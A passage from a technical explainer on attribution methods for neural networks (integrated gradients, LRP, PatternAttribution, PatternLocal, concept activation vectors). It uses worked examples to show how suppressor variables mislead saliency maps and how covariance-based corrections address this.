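*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients to address a different weakness of the gradient. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero even though increasing x caused the rise. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies the average for each input i by xᵢ − xᵢ′. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w along the whole line, so input i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). Shrikumar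 and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference input, and gives the same formula for a linear classifier.

The table shows the result of each formula for the two sensors, with weights (1, −1). In this case the label is 1 and the heartbeat is 3, so the input is (4, 3).

| Method | Formula for a linear classifier | Result for input (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | w, usually as absolute values | (1, −1), shown as (1, 1) |
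| SmoothGrad, DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | w | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP (z-rule) | w⊙x | (4, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | w⊙(x − x′) | (4, −3) if the baseline is (0, 0) |
| w²-rule | (w⊙w / w·w) f(x) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues write that gradient-based techniques, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all reduce to the weight vector for linear models. That is true only of the first two rows of the table. They are right that all these methods can mark a suppressor as important, but a suppressor's weight is the same for every case, while its LRP score changes from case to case and is zero whenever the suppressor itself is zero.

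### The same label with two different disturbances

The next table shows gradient times input for both labels, with a heartbeat of 3 or −3. The last two columns split each result into the contributions of the signal and the distractor.

| Label | Heartbeat | Input x | Gradient times input | Part from the signal | Part from the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (1, 0) | (3, −3) |
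| +1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) | (1, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| −1 | 3 | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | (−1, 0) | (3, −3) |
| −1 | −3 | (−4, −3) | (−4, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 3) |

In the first row, the attributions 4 and −3 add up to 1, which is the label. In the second row, the label and the sum are the same, but both signs have flipped. Across all four rows, the signs change with the heartbeat, not with the label. Someone who read the second row's map as evidence about the label would conclude that channel 1 counted against the correct answer and channel 2 supported it.

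The sizes of the attributions also depend mostly on the heartbeat. With a heartbeat of 30, the attributions for label 1 would be (31, −30), although the score would still be 1. Over the four cases in the table, the heartbeat accounts for 90% of the variance in channel 1's attribution and all of the variance in channel 2's.

The heartbeat cancels in the score because the classifier adds its contributions, 3 and −3. An attribution map shows each input's term before the addition, so nothing cancels. Kindermans and colleagues argue that these distractor terms make z-rule maps of image networks look noisy. The map still describes the arithmetic correctly, since setting channel 2 to zero in the first row would raise the score from 1 to 4.

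Noise that no weights can cancel also gets into the map. In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues added independent noise to images of handwritten digits and trained a small network to classify them. Without noise, the z-rule maps were crisp, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero and got no score. As the noise increased, the z-rule maps got worse, while the saliency maps stayed fairly stable. The evaluation was preliminary and done by eye, but the result fits their interpretation of the formula, that anyone using the z-rule implicitly assumes that the data contain no noise and that every input direction is informative.

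### Changing the baseline or averaging

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with a score near zero. For the two sensors, every point with x₁ = x₂ has a score of exactly zero, so this advice still allows infinitely many baselines. They give very different attributions for the input (4, 3):

| Baseline | Input minus baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
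| (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (6, 6) | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) |

The first row is the z-rule and the third is the w²-rule. Every attribution adds up to 1, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them. Any two numbers that add up to 1 are the attribution for some baseline on this line.

Only the baseline (3, 3) gives the signal's own contribution, and (3, 3) is the distractor here. Kindermans and colleagues likewise note that choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor. If the heartbeat is −3, the right baseline is (−3, −3), so no fixed baseline works for every case. From the weights, we can tell only that the right baseline lies on the line of points with a score of zero. Finding it on that line requires knowing how the data vary, which PatternAttribution, an extension of deep Taylor decomposition, learns from the data.

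Averaging over many baselines doesn't help. Expected Gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that draws its baselines from the data. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) includes it in its comparisons. For a linear classifier, averaging over these baselines gives wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the same result as a single baseline at the data mean. This is also the interventional Shapley value. Both sensors average zero, so the result is again (4, −3). Averaging gradient times input over noisy copies of the case, as in SmoothGrad, doesn't change the result either, because the added noise averages out and the case's own heartbeat is the same in every copy.

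Averaging over different cases with the same label removes the heartbeat. The first two rows of the table of cases average to (1, 0), which is the signal's contribution. But this average describes the class, so it no longer explains an individual decision. Averaging also requires keeping the signs to remove the heartbeat. Many people rank inputs by the average absolute attribution, which here is 3 for both channels.

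Schwarzenberg and Castle tested integrated gradients on data that combine a flat region with a distractor. The signal z lies along (1, 0), the distractor lies along (1, 1), and a small network recovers z as x₁ − x₂ and then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − z). Integrated gradients solved the problem of flat regions, correctly giving credit to channel 1, but not the problem of distractors, because it also gave a significant share to channel 2, which contains only the distractor. For example, if z is 2 and the distractor is 3, the input is (5, 3), where the gradient is zero for both channels. On the line from (0, 0) to this input, the output rises only over the first half, so the average gradient is (0.5, −0.5) and the attributions are (2.5, −1.5).

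For a linear classifier, this result follows from the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify their method. Under one axiom, the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the functions' attributions. Another gives zero to any input that a function does not depend on. The function that returns xᵢ depends on no other input, so by completeness input i gets the whole difference xᵢ − xᵢ′. The linear score is a weighted sum of such functions, so input i must get wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). With a fixed baseline, any method that satisfies all three conditions must give a suppressor a nonzero score in almost every case. None of these conditions involves the data. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as meaningful sanity checks but object that they do not define a correct explanation.

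### Results for other attribution methods

Wilming and colleagues (2023) extend this analysis to methods that do not use gradients. They derive the score that each method gives to each input of the best linear classifier in their two-channel Gaussian problem.

The table shows the methods applied to the earlier Gaussian example with weights (1, 2). The case has label +1, inputs (1.1, 0.2) and a score of 1.5. The rows use different units, so the comparison that matters is whether each method gives channel 2 zero.

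| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Partial dependence plot, interventional SHAP | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Observational SHAP | 1.38 | 0.12 |
| Counterfactual: smallest change that reaches the boundary | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Recovered pattern | 1 | 0 |
| M-plot | 1.27 | 0 |
| FIRM | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values on R², from the full model only | 0.84 | 0 |

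The first five rows mark the suppressor, and so do pixel flipping and permutation importance, which people also use to test explanations. Keeping only the highest-ranked input would not fix this, because the gradient, LIME and the counterfactual all rank the suppressor first.

LIME draws random points around the case, computes the classifier's score at each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If the classifier is itself linear, the fitted weights are approximately proportional to w. Wilming and colleagues take this result from earlier work in which the random points have independent coordinates, so the calculation doesn't include the correlation between the two channels.

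A partial dependence plot shows the average score for each value of one input, keeping the distribution of the other inputs the same throughout. For channel 2, this average is 2x₂, so the plot is a sloping line. Interventional SHAP gives the same values here because both channels average zero. The counterfactual moves the case from (1.1, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.4), changing the suppressor twice as much as the signal channel.

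By definition, the suppressor's integrated gradients score is w₂(x₂ − x₂′), but the formula printed in the 2023 paper contains the squares of the inputs. The correct score is zero whenever the baseline and the input have the same value in channel 2, although Wilming and colleagues state that it is nonzero for every baseline other than the input itself. Their conclusion still holds for any fixed baseline, because x₂ changes from case to case.

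### Why some methods give the suppressor zero

An M-plot also shows an average score for each value of one input, but it averages only over cases that have that value. In the Gaussian example, cases with a given x₂ have an average x₁ of −2x₂ because of the shared noise. Their average score is therefore −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0, and the plot for channel 2 is a flat line. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of the values in an M-plot, so it is zero for channel 2. The flat line also means that channel 2 has no covariance with the score, so channel 2's entry in the recovered pattern is zero.

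The fourth method that gives the suppressor a score of zero divides R², the share of the label's variance that a regression explains, among the inputs. For standardized inputs, R² is the sum of each input's weight times its correlation with the label. The suppressor's correlation with the label is zero, so its term is zero too. The suppressor gets zero only if all the terms come from the full model. The original version of the method trains a separate model for each subset of the inputs. In the example, R² rises from 0.69 with channel 1 alone to 0.84 with both channels, and the suppressor gets half of the increase, about 0.08. Wilming and colleagues get a small negative score for this version because they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 instead of using least-squares weights.

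According to Wilming and colleagues, the zeros arise because all four methods use the statistics of the data, including the correlations between inputs. An attribution method has to use the data in some way, because the same classifier can suit two very different datasets. Suppose the channels are x₁ = y/2 + e₁ and x₂ = −y/2 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise of equal variance. The best weights are again proportional to (1, −1), but here each channel contains half of the signal and the classifier combines them. A method that receives only the weights and the input (4, 3) must give the same attribution for this dataset as for the two sensors, so it can't show whether channel 2 carries the label or only cancels a disturbance.

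But a method that uses the correlations can still give a suppressor a nonzero attribution, as the row for observational SHAP shows. On its own, x₂ = 0.2 leaves the expected score at 0, as in the M-plot. Once x₁ = 1.1 is known, the expected score is 1.27, and adding x₂ raises it to 1.5. Observational SHAP gives channel 2 half of this second increase, or 0.12. Any method that credits an input for what it adds to the others will usually give a suppressor a nonzero attribution. The four methods that give zero avoid this because they relate each input separately to the output or the label. For the same reason, they can miss interactions, as with the hallway light, where the M-plot is flat for both switches.

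The M-plot and FIRM, like the recovered pattern, can mark the suppressor if the classifier does not have the best weights. In the Gaussian example, FIRM gives channel 2 a score of 0.77 if the classifier uses only channel 1. The R² terms stay zero for any weights because they use the correlation with the label, not with the classifier's output.

The analysis covers only suppressors that are independent of the label, but Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with it. If channel 2 also contained a small part of the signal, a nonzero score would no longer be a mistake in itself, and they acknowledge that the correct value would be unclear.

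## Extending the correction to neural networks

A deep network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so there is no single weight vector to multiply by the covariance matrix of the data to get the signal direction. Researchers have instead corrected each neuron separately, corrected a linear approximation of the network around one input, or trained networks whose gradients need less correction.

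### A signal direction for every neuron

Kindermans and colleagues correct the neurons one at a time. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the neuron is a linear model with inputs x, weights w and output y = w·x, so it has its own signal direction. The inputs are pixels in the first layer and the outputs of the previous layer in every later one.

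The weights alone don't determine the signal direction. Write the neuron's input as x = s + d, where the signal s produces the whole output and the distractor d produces none of it, so w·s = y and w·d = 0. Any vector u for which w·u is not zero then gives a possible signal, namely u times y/(w·u). To choose between these candidates, Kindermans and colleagues introduce a quality measure, ρ (rho), that uses the data. If S(x) is the estimated signal for input x, then

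ρ(S) = 1 − max corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))),

where the maximum is over all vectors v. In words, subtract the estimated signal from the input and find the linear combination of the remainder that best predicts the neuron's output. A good estimate leaves nothing in the remainder to predict from, so ρ is 1. If the remainder still predicts the output perfectly, ρ is 0.

The table applies the measure to a neuron that reads the two sensors with weights (1, −1).

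| Assumed signal | Estimate S(x) | Remainder | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the weights | (0.5, −0.5) y | (d + y/2, d + y/2) | 0.76 |
| Along an arbitrary direction, (0, 1) | (0, −1) y | (d + y, d + y) | 0.55 |
| Along the recovered pattern | (1, 0) y | (d, d) | 1 |
| The whole input | (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | Undefined |

The last row shows the assumption behind gradient times input. This assumption leaves no remainder, so ρ cannot penalize it for including the heartbeat in the signal.

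For one neuron with output y, the recovered pattern a gives the signal estimate S(x) = a y, which Kindermans and colleagues call the linear estimator. Subtracting this estimate from the input x leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with y, so the estimate's ρ is 1.

### Separate directions for active and inactive cases

The ReLU complicates this. It discards negative sums, so training only has to make the weights cancel the distractors that occur when the sum is positive. The inactive cases may contain quite different distractors. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one direction for each group. For the active cases it is

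a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y])),

where E₊ is the average over cases with a positive sum and E is the average over all cases. The formula for a₋ has the same form. In the two-sensor example, the active cases are the two with label +1. Their average input is (1, 0), their output is always 1, and the overall average output is 0, so a₊ is (1, 0), as it should be.

Unlike the linear estimator, a₊ changes when a constant is added to the inputs. If both sensors read 10 units higher, the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same, but the average input over the active cases becomes (11, 10), and so does a₊. The suppressor's entry is now nearly the same as that of the signal channel, while ρ is still 1. Kindermans and colleagues state that the two-part estimator reduces to the linear one whenever the relation between input and output is linear, but this also requires the distractor to average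 zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to later layers generally have positive averages, and a₊ in those layers mixes the signal direction with the average input.

### The backward pass

Kindermans and colleagues use these directions in two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both work as follows:

1. Run training images through the network and record each neuron's inputs and its weighted sum.
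2. Compute a₊ for every weight vector.
3. Run the image of interest through the network and note which ReLUs are active.
4. Start from the score of the chosen class and pass it back to the pixels as in the gradient calculation, stopping at inactive ReLUs. PatternNet uses a₊ in place of each weight vector w, and PatternAttribution uses w⊙a₊.

PatternNet estimates the signal and shows it as a picture in the input image's colors. PatternAttribution produces a heat map of how much the signal in each pixel adds to the score. For a single neuron whose inputs are the two sensors, both methods return (1, 0) times the output regardless of the heartbeat, whereas gradient times input changes with it.

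The formulas cover networks made of linear neurons, ReLUs and max-pooling, but not the attention layers of transformers, which multiply activations by one another.

### Results on VGG-16

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They estimated the signal directions from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. They used the other half to find the best v for each neuron, and then computed ρ on 50,000 new images.

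The weights removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. The learned directions removed much more in every layer. The linear and two-part estimators performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part estimator was best in the dense layers at the end of the network.

This is good evidence that a neuron's weights don't show what its input looks like when it responds. The evidence is weaker for Kindermans and colleagues' other conclusion, that the network's neurons mostly serve to cancel distractors, because a low ρ for the weights can also come from redundant inputs. In the earlier example, two channels each contain the label plus independent noise of variance 0.1. If a neuron reads only the first channel, subtracting the estimate along its weights leaves the second unchanged.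 The second channel has a correlation of 0.91 with the neuron's output, so ρ is only 0.09, although the neuron doesn't cancel anything.

The comparison also favors the learned directions, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by maximizing ρ. By the definition above, the linear estimator scores exactly 1 on the data used to compute it. They still report considerable leftover correlation in the dense layers, probably because they measured the output there after the ReLU.

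A second test looked at the whole network. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total attribution, and replaced up to 100 of them, highest first, with their average color. If a map has found the pixels that matter to the network, the predicted probability of the original class should fall quickly. From slowest to fastest fall, the rankings came out in this order:

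| Ranking of the patches | Assumed signal of each neuron |
|---|---|
| Random order | None |
| Linear estimator | a |
| Weights (w²-rule) | w |
| Gradient times input (z-rule) | The whole input |
| PatternAttribution | a₊ |

PatternAttribution performed best by a large margin. The linear estimator did worse than the weights here, even though it had done much better than them on single neurons, so a better direction for each neuron doesn't guarantee a better map for the network.

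Schwarzenberg and Castle later ran a similar test on VGG-16 with more methods. PatternAttribution did about as well as Guided Backprop, Expected Gradients and two variants of SmoothGrad. Like the plain gradient, it assigns zero to every input where the output is flat. Their method, Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients, avoids this by computing integrated gradients with PatternAttribution's modified gradient. It came first in the test, though they note that researchers dispute whether removing patches is a valid measure.

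For a linear model, the combined method multiplies each integrated-gradients score by the corresponding pattern entry. With the two sensors, a zero baseline and a label of +1, this gives (4, 0) when the heartbeat is 3 and (−2, 0) when it is −3. The suppressor correctly gets zero in both cases, but channel 1's score still includes the heartbeat, which can reverse the score's sign.

### Why correct neurons can add up to a wrong map

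PatternNet and PatternAttribution define a neuron's signal using that neuron's own output rather than the label. In a single-layer classifier, the output and the label are nearly the same. But a hidden neuron's output may consist mostly of a disturbance that a later layer cancels. In that case, the neuron's signal direction is mostly the direction of the disturbance.

Suppose a small network has two hidden neurons that read the two sensors and compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and an output neuron that computes h₁ − 2h₂. The output is still x₁ − x₂. But h₁ equals s + 2d, and the heartbeat accounts for 16/17 of its variance. The covariances of h₁ with the two sensors are 9 and 8, so its signal direction is (9/17, 8/17), or about (0.53, 0.47).

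Only h₁ varies with the label among the hidden neurons, so the output neuron's signal direction is (1, 0). The backward pass therefore correctly assigns all the credit to h₁. It then divides that credit between the channels in the proportions 0.53 and 0.47.

| Method, for an output of 1 | Network with one layer | Network with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| PatternNet | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
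| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| Covariance of the inputs with the final output | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Every neuron's direction is correct by the definition of ρ, but the channel without signal gets almost half of the total. The linear and two-part estimators give the same result here. The two networks compute the same function but get different attributions, so the pattern methods also lack implementation invariance, which requires networks with identical outputs to get identical attributions. Schwarzenberg and Castle left open whether their combined method has this property. It does not, since for the input (4, 3) it gives (4, 0) with one layer and about (2.1, 1.4) with two.

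The last row of the table avoids the problem by going directly from the final output to the inputs. In a network for photographs, though, this covariance would give one average picture per class and could not explain an individual image, because the object's position varies from photo to photo.

### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows a related failure in deep networks. Many methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produce maps that barely depend on the last layers, even though those layers decide the class.

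This happens because the backward pass multiplies by a matrix at each layer, so the whole pass amounts to multiplying by a long product of matrices. If all the patterns in a layer point in nearly the same direction, the result points that way too, almost regardless of the values received from the layer above. Over several layers, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The later layers can then change only the length and sign of the map.

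The small network above shows the beginning of this. Its hidden neurons have weights (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Their signal directions, (0.53, 0.47) and (1, 1), are only 3 degrees apart, because the heartbeat dominates the covariance matrix, and multiplying by that matrix turns both weight vectors towards the heartbeat's direction. Sixt and colleagues compare this multiplication to one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which data vary most. In almost all layers of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest, so the patterns largely share one direction.

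Their derivation replaces the overall average of y in the formula for a₊ with the average over active cases, so it doesn't exactly describe the original estimator. The original formula adds a component along the average input, which may bring a layer's patterns even closer together.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues fed two random vectors into the backward pass at the final layer and computed the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors at each earlier layer. For both pattern methods, the cosine rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT did not converge. Methods that converged also produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer's weights, a PatternAttribution map kept its shape and only switched sign.

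The case against PatternAttribution is less complete than the case against PatternNet. PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the weights, and Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the product must converge. They observed convergence, at a slower rate, using a single set of patterns. They also suggest that convergence might be desirable for PatternNet if the common direction is the signal, but this can't be right for two classes with different signals. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" should mark different pixels.

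These findings are compatible with PatternAttribution's success in the patch test. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs contain a single object class. A map that highlights the object can therefore score well even if it doesn't depend on the class.

Kindermans and colleagues also compared the maps by eye and judged theirs the sharpest, but sharp outlines are weak evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains how several other methods, including Guided Backprop, deep Taylor decomposition and one version of LRP, can produce maps with recognizable objects without any learned signal. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the map is approximately the input image.

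A hidden neuron is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. These methods drop negative contributions during the backward pass, which leaves a sum of active neurons' weight vectors with positive coefficients. In that sum, the components perpendicular to the input cancel out and the component along the input remains. Because this can also happen in an untrained network, a clear picture of the object doesn't show what a network has learned. Zheng and colleagues do not analyze the pattern methods.

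### Correcting a local linear approximation

PatternLocal, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced in 2025, treats the whole network as one function and doesn't look at its neurons. It corrects a linear approximation of that function around a single input:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by grouping the pixels of an image into patches.
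2. Fit a linear approximation with weights w around the input, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient.
3. Apply these weights to the training cases, which gives each case an approximate output ỹ = w·x, and weight the cases by their closeness to the input.
4. Compute the weighted covariance of each feature with ỹ and divide it by the weighted variance of ỹ.

The last step applies the procedure of Haufe and colleagues within a neighborhood. Adding a ridge penalty increases the divisor, but every entry is still divided by the same number, so the relative importance of the features doesn't change.

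The developers illustrate the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so it depends on the interaction between s₁ and s₂. The input x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −2, the gradient is (−2, 1, 3), so the suppressor has the largest entry. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the data gives (−2, 1, 0), which correctly assigns zero to the suppressor.

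*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions* states this result for any weighting that depends only on distance. However, its calculation uses the covariances of the full dataset, which apply only when the neighborhood is very wide. The next table gives the result for different neighborhoods when s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian with variance 1 and the cases are weighted by a Gaussian centered on the input.

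| Width of the neighborhood (standard deviation) | PatternLocal result, with the first entry set to −2 |
|---|---|
| Very wide | (−2, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (−2, 0.95, 0.11) |
| 2 | (−2, 0.78, 0.56) |
| 1 | (−2, 0.67, 1.33) |
| 0.5 | (−2, 0.78, 2.22) |
| Very narrow | (−2, 1, 3) |

In a narrow neighborhood, the cases vary equally in every direction, whatever the full dataset looks like. The local covariance matrix is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so multiplying by it only rescales the gradient and doesn't correct its direction. A wide neighborhood works here because the disturbance has the same structure everywhere. If the disturbance affected the inputs differently in different regions, a wide neighborhood would average over them and could give the wrong correction. The right width therefore depends on the data.

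The developers chose the width that brought the maps closest to the known correct answers on validation images. They tuned the competing methods that had settings in the same way, so the comparison is fair. However, someone with a real dataset has no correct answers to tune against.

Their first test used XAI-TRIS, a set of synthetic images in which the informative pixels are known. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the two nonlinear tasks, one with an interaction between two shapes and one with shapes that move and rotate. But when the shapes moved against a background of correlated noise, simple edge filters that don't use the model did as well or better. In a further experiment on the interaction task, the developers gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal stayed stable while the other methods got worse, as expected if it removes suppressors.

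The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, and its results are mixed. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the average distance the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The second is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, top scores only | Share outside, whole map | Share outside, top scores only |
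|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.171 | 93% | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods. It had the smallest distance only after the developers removed all scores below 0.9 (the maximum is 1). They argue that this comparison is more realistic because people look mainly at the most strongly highlighted regions. Even then, integrated gradients put a larger share of its importance on the lesions on average, although its results varied enormously between scans. PatternLocal's results suffered partly because it scored patches of pixels, which don't follow the outlines of the lesions.

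PatternLocal needs enough training data near each input, and each feature must represent roughly the same thing in every input. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't.

A related method, PatternGAM, applies the correction to additive models, which predict by summing one curve per input. Such a model can give a suppressor a steep curve for the same reason a linear model gives it a large weight. PatternGAM replaces the model's curves with a forward model for each input.

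### Networks trained to resist small changes

One can also change the network instead of correcting the explanation. After adversarial training, the gradients of image networks look much more like the object in the picture. For linear models, this training acts like a ridge penalty.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most relevant ones. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so it should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels. Across four image datasets, gradients of ordinary networks passed this test in some cases and failed badly in others, while gradients of adversarially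 trained networks passed fairly consistently.

A gradient can fail this test and still describe the network correctly. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best linear classifier has weights (1, 2). Keeping only the channel with the larger weight gives an accuracy of 50%, and keeping only the other gives 93.1%, so DiffROAR is −43 percentage points. Yet the gradient correctly describes how the classifier responds to each channel. The score is negative because DiffROAR measures how much information the selected pixels carry about the label, and the channel with the larger weight is a suppressor, which carries none on its own.

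Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST and used it to identify another cause of failure. Each image has a handwritten digit in the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a fixed square pattern in the other half. Only the digit determines the class. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the error to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. Leakage differs from suppression because the square pattern contains no noise that would help clean up the digit. So gradients can mark uninformative pixels even when the data contain no distractor to cancel, and multiplying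 by a covariance matrix is not designed to correct that.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for why robust networks have better gradients. They model natural images, which fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change to an image can be split into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part that leads off it. They call a network off-manifold robust if changes off the surface contribute little to the network's total response to random noise. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to the network's gradient lying almost entirely along the surface.

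The Gaussian example roughly illustrates this. Its data vary mostly along (1, −0.10), so a line in that direction can stand in for the surface. With the weights (1, 2), 87% of the gradient's squared length comes from its component perpendicular to this line, and the same share of the response to random noise comes from movement off the line. With the ridge-penalized weights (1, 0.26), the share falls to 12%.

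In experiments, Srinivas and colleagues found off-manifold robustness after adversarial training, after training with a penalty on the gradient's size, and after averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input. They measured how similar the gradients were to those of a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images, to avoid judging maps by eye. This similarity correlated well with off-manifold robustness. But more robustness is not always better. They distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect the gradients and the accuracy differently.

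They also make a stronger claim that conflicts with the suppressor examples. They define an image's signal pixels as the smallest set whose removal leaves the remaining pixels, the distractors, independent of the label. Their second theorem states that the gradient of the best possible classifier is confined to the signal pixels. In the Gaussian example, channel 1 is the signal by this definition and channel 2 is the distractor, but the best classifier has its larger weight on channel 2. The theorem seems to need a further assumption, that the distractor pixels are independent of the signal pixels within each class. This would hold for a background unrelated to the object, but not if lighting affected both the object and the background.

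That exception matters if you hope to avoid the problem by training a robust network. In the linear example, the ridge penalty shrank the suppressor's weight but never removed it. BlockMNIST contains no suppressor of this kind, so although robust networks succeeded there, that doesn't show that their gradients would exclude a suppressor.

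## Finding and using concept directions inside a network

The methods above explain an output that the network computes. Researchers also study concepts that the network has no output for, such as whether a photograph contains a ruler or a sentence is true. They usually use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations to distinguish examples with the concept from examples without it.

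A probe is a linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as its inputs x, so its weight vector differs from the signal direction for the same reason as in any other linear classifier. The distractors are the other things that the layer represents. The choice between the two directions matters in practice because people use concept directions to change networks as well as to describe them.

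### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that is meant to stand for a concept. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test how sensitive a network's decisions are to a concept, a procedure called TCAV. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe it as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations for examples with and without the concept.
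2. Train a linear classifier on them, most often a support vector machine (SVM), and use its weight vector as the CAV, h.
3. For each example with the concept, compute the gradient g of a class score with respect to the activations. The sensitivity is g·h, the rate at which the score changes when the activations move along h.
4. The TCAV score is the share of these examples with a positive sensitivity.

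A TCAV score above 0.5 means that the concept raises the class score in most examples, and one below 0.5 means that it lowers the class score in most examples. The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the class score only slightly in every example still gets a TCAV score of 1.

Step 3 is meaningful only if moving along h resembles adding the concept, which is what the signal direction describes. The earlier Gaussian example, treated as a layer with two neurons, shows what goes wrong when h is the weight vector instead. The concept moves the activations along (1, 0), and the best probe has weights (1, 2). The table gives the sensitivity for three possible versions of the later layers.

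| Class score computed by the later layers | Gradient | Sensitivity along the signal (1, 0) | Sensitivity along the weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, the class score depends only on neuron 2, which is unrelated to the concept, yet the CAV from the weights gives a TCAV score of 1. In the third row, the class score is higher on average when the concept is present, but the TCAV score is 0. The gradient is correct in both rows, and the error comes from the direction it is multiplied by.

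### Regressing the activations on the concept

Pahde and colleagues therefore propose a pattern-based CAV. The usual version fits the concept label t from the activations. Theirs fits the activations from the label:

minimize ‖A − t hᵀ − b‖ over h and b,

where A has one row of activations per example, t lists the labels and b is a constant for each neuron. This is a separate regression for every neuron, with the label as the only predictor, so each entry of h is an ordinary regression slope:

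h = cov(activations, t) / var(t).

With labels 0 and 1, the slope h is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. With labels −1 and +1, h has the same direction but half the length. Like the covariance between inputs and labels earlier, h can be computed without a classifier.

As with the earlier changes of units, scaling up one neuron's activations increases its pattern entry in proportion and shrinks its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression. It is therefore more exact to say that the pattern scales with the activations than to call it invariant to scaling, as Pahde and colleagues do. They note that people training CAVs commonly skip normalization, which makes this difference between the pattern and the weights important in practice.

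### Tests on image networks

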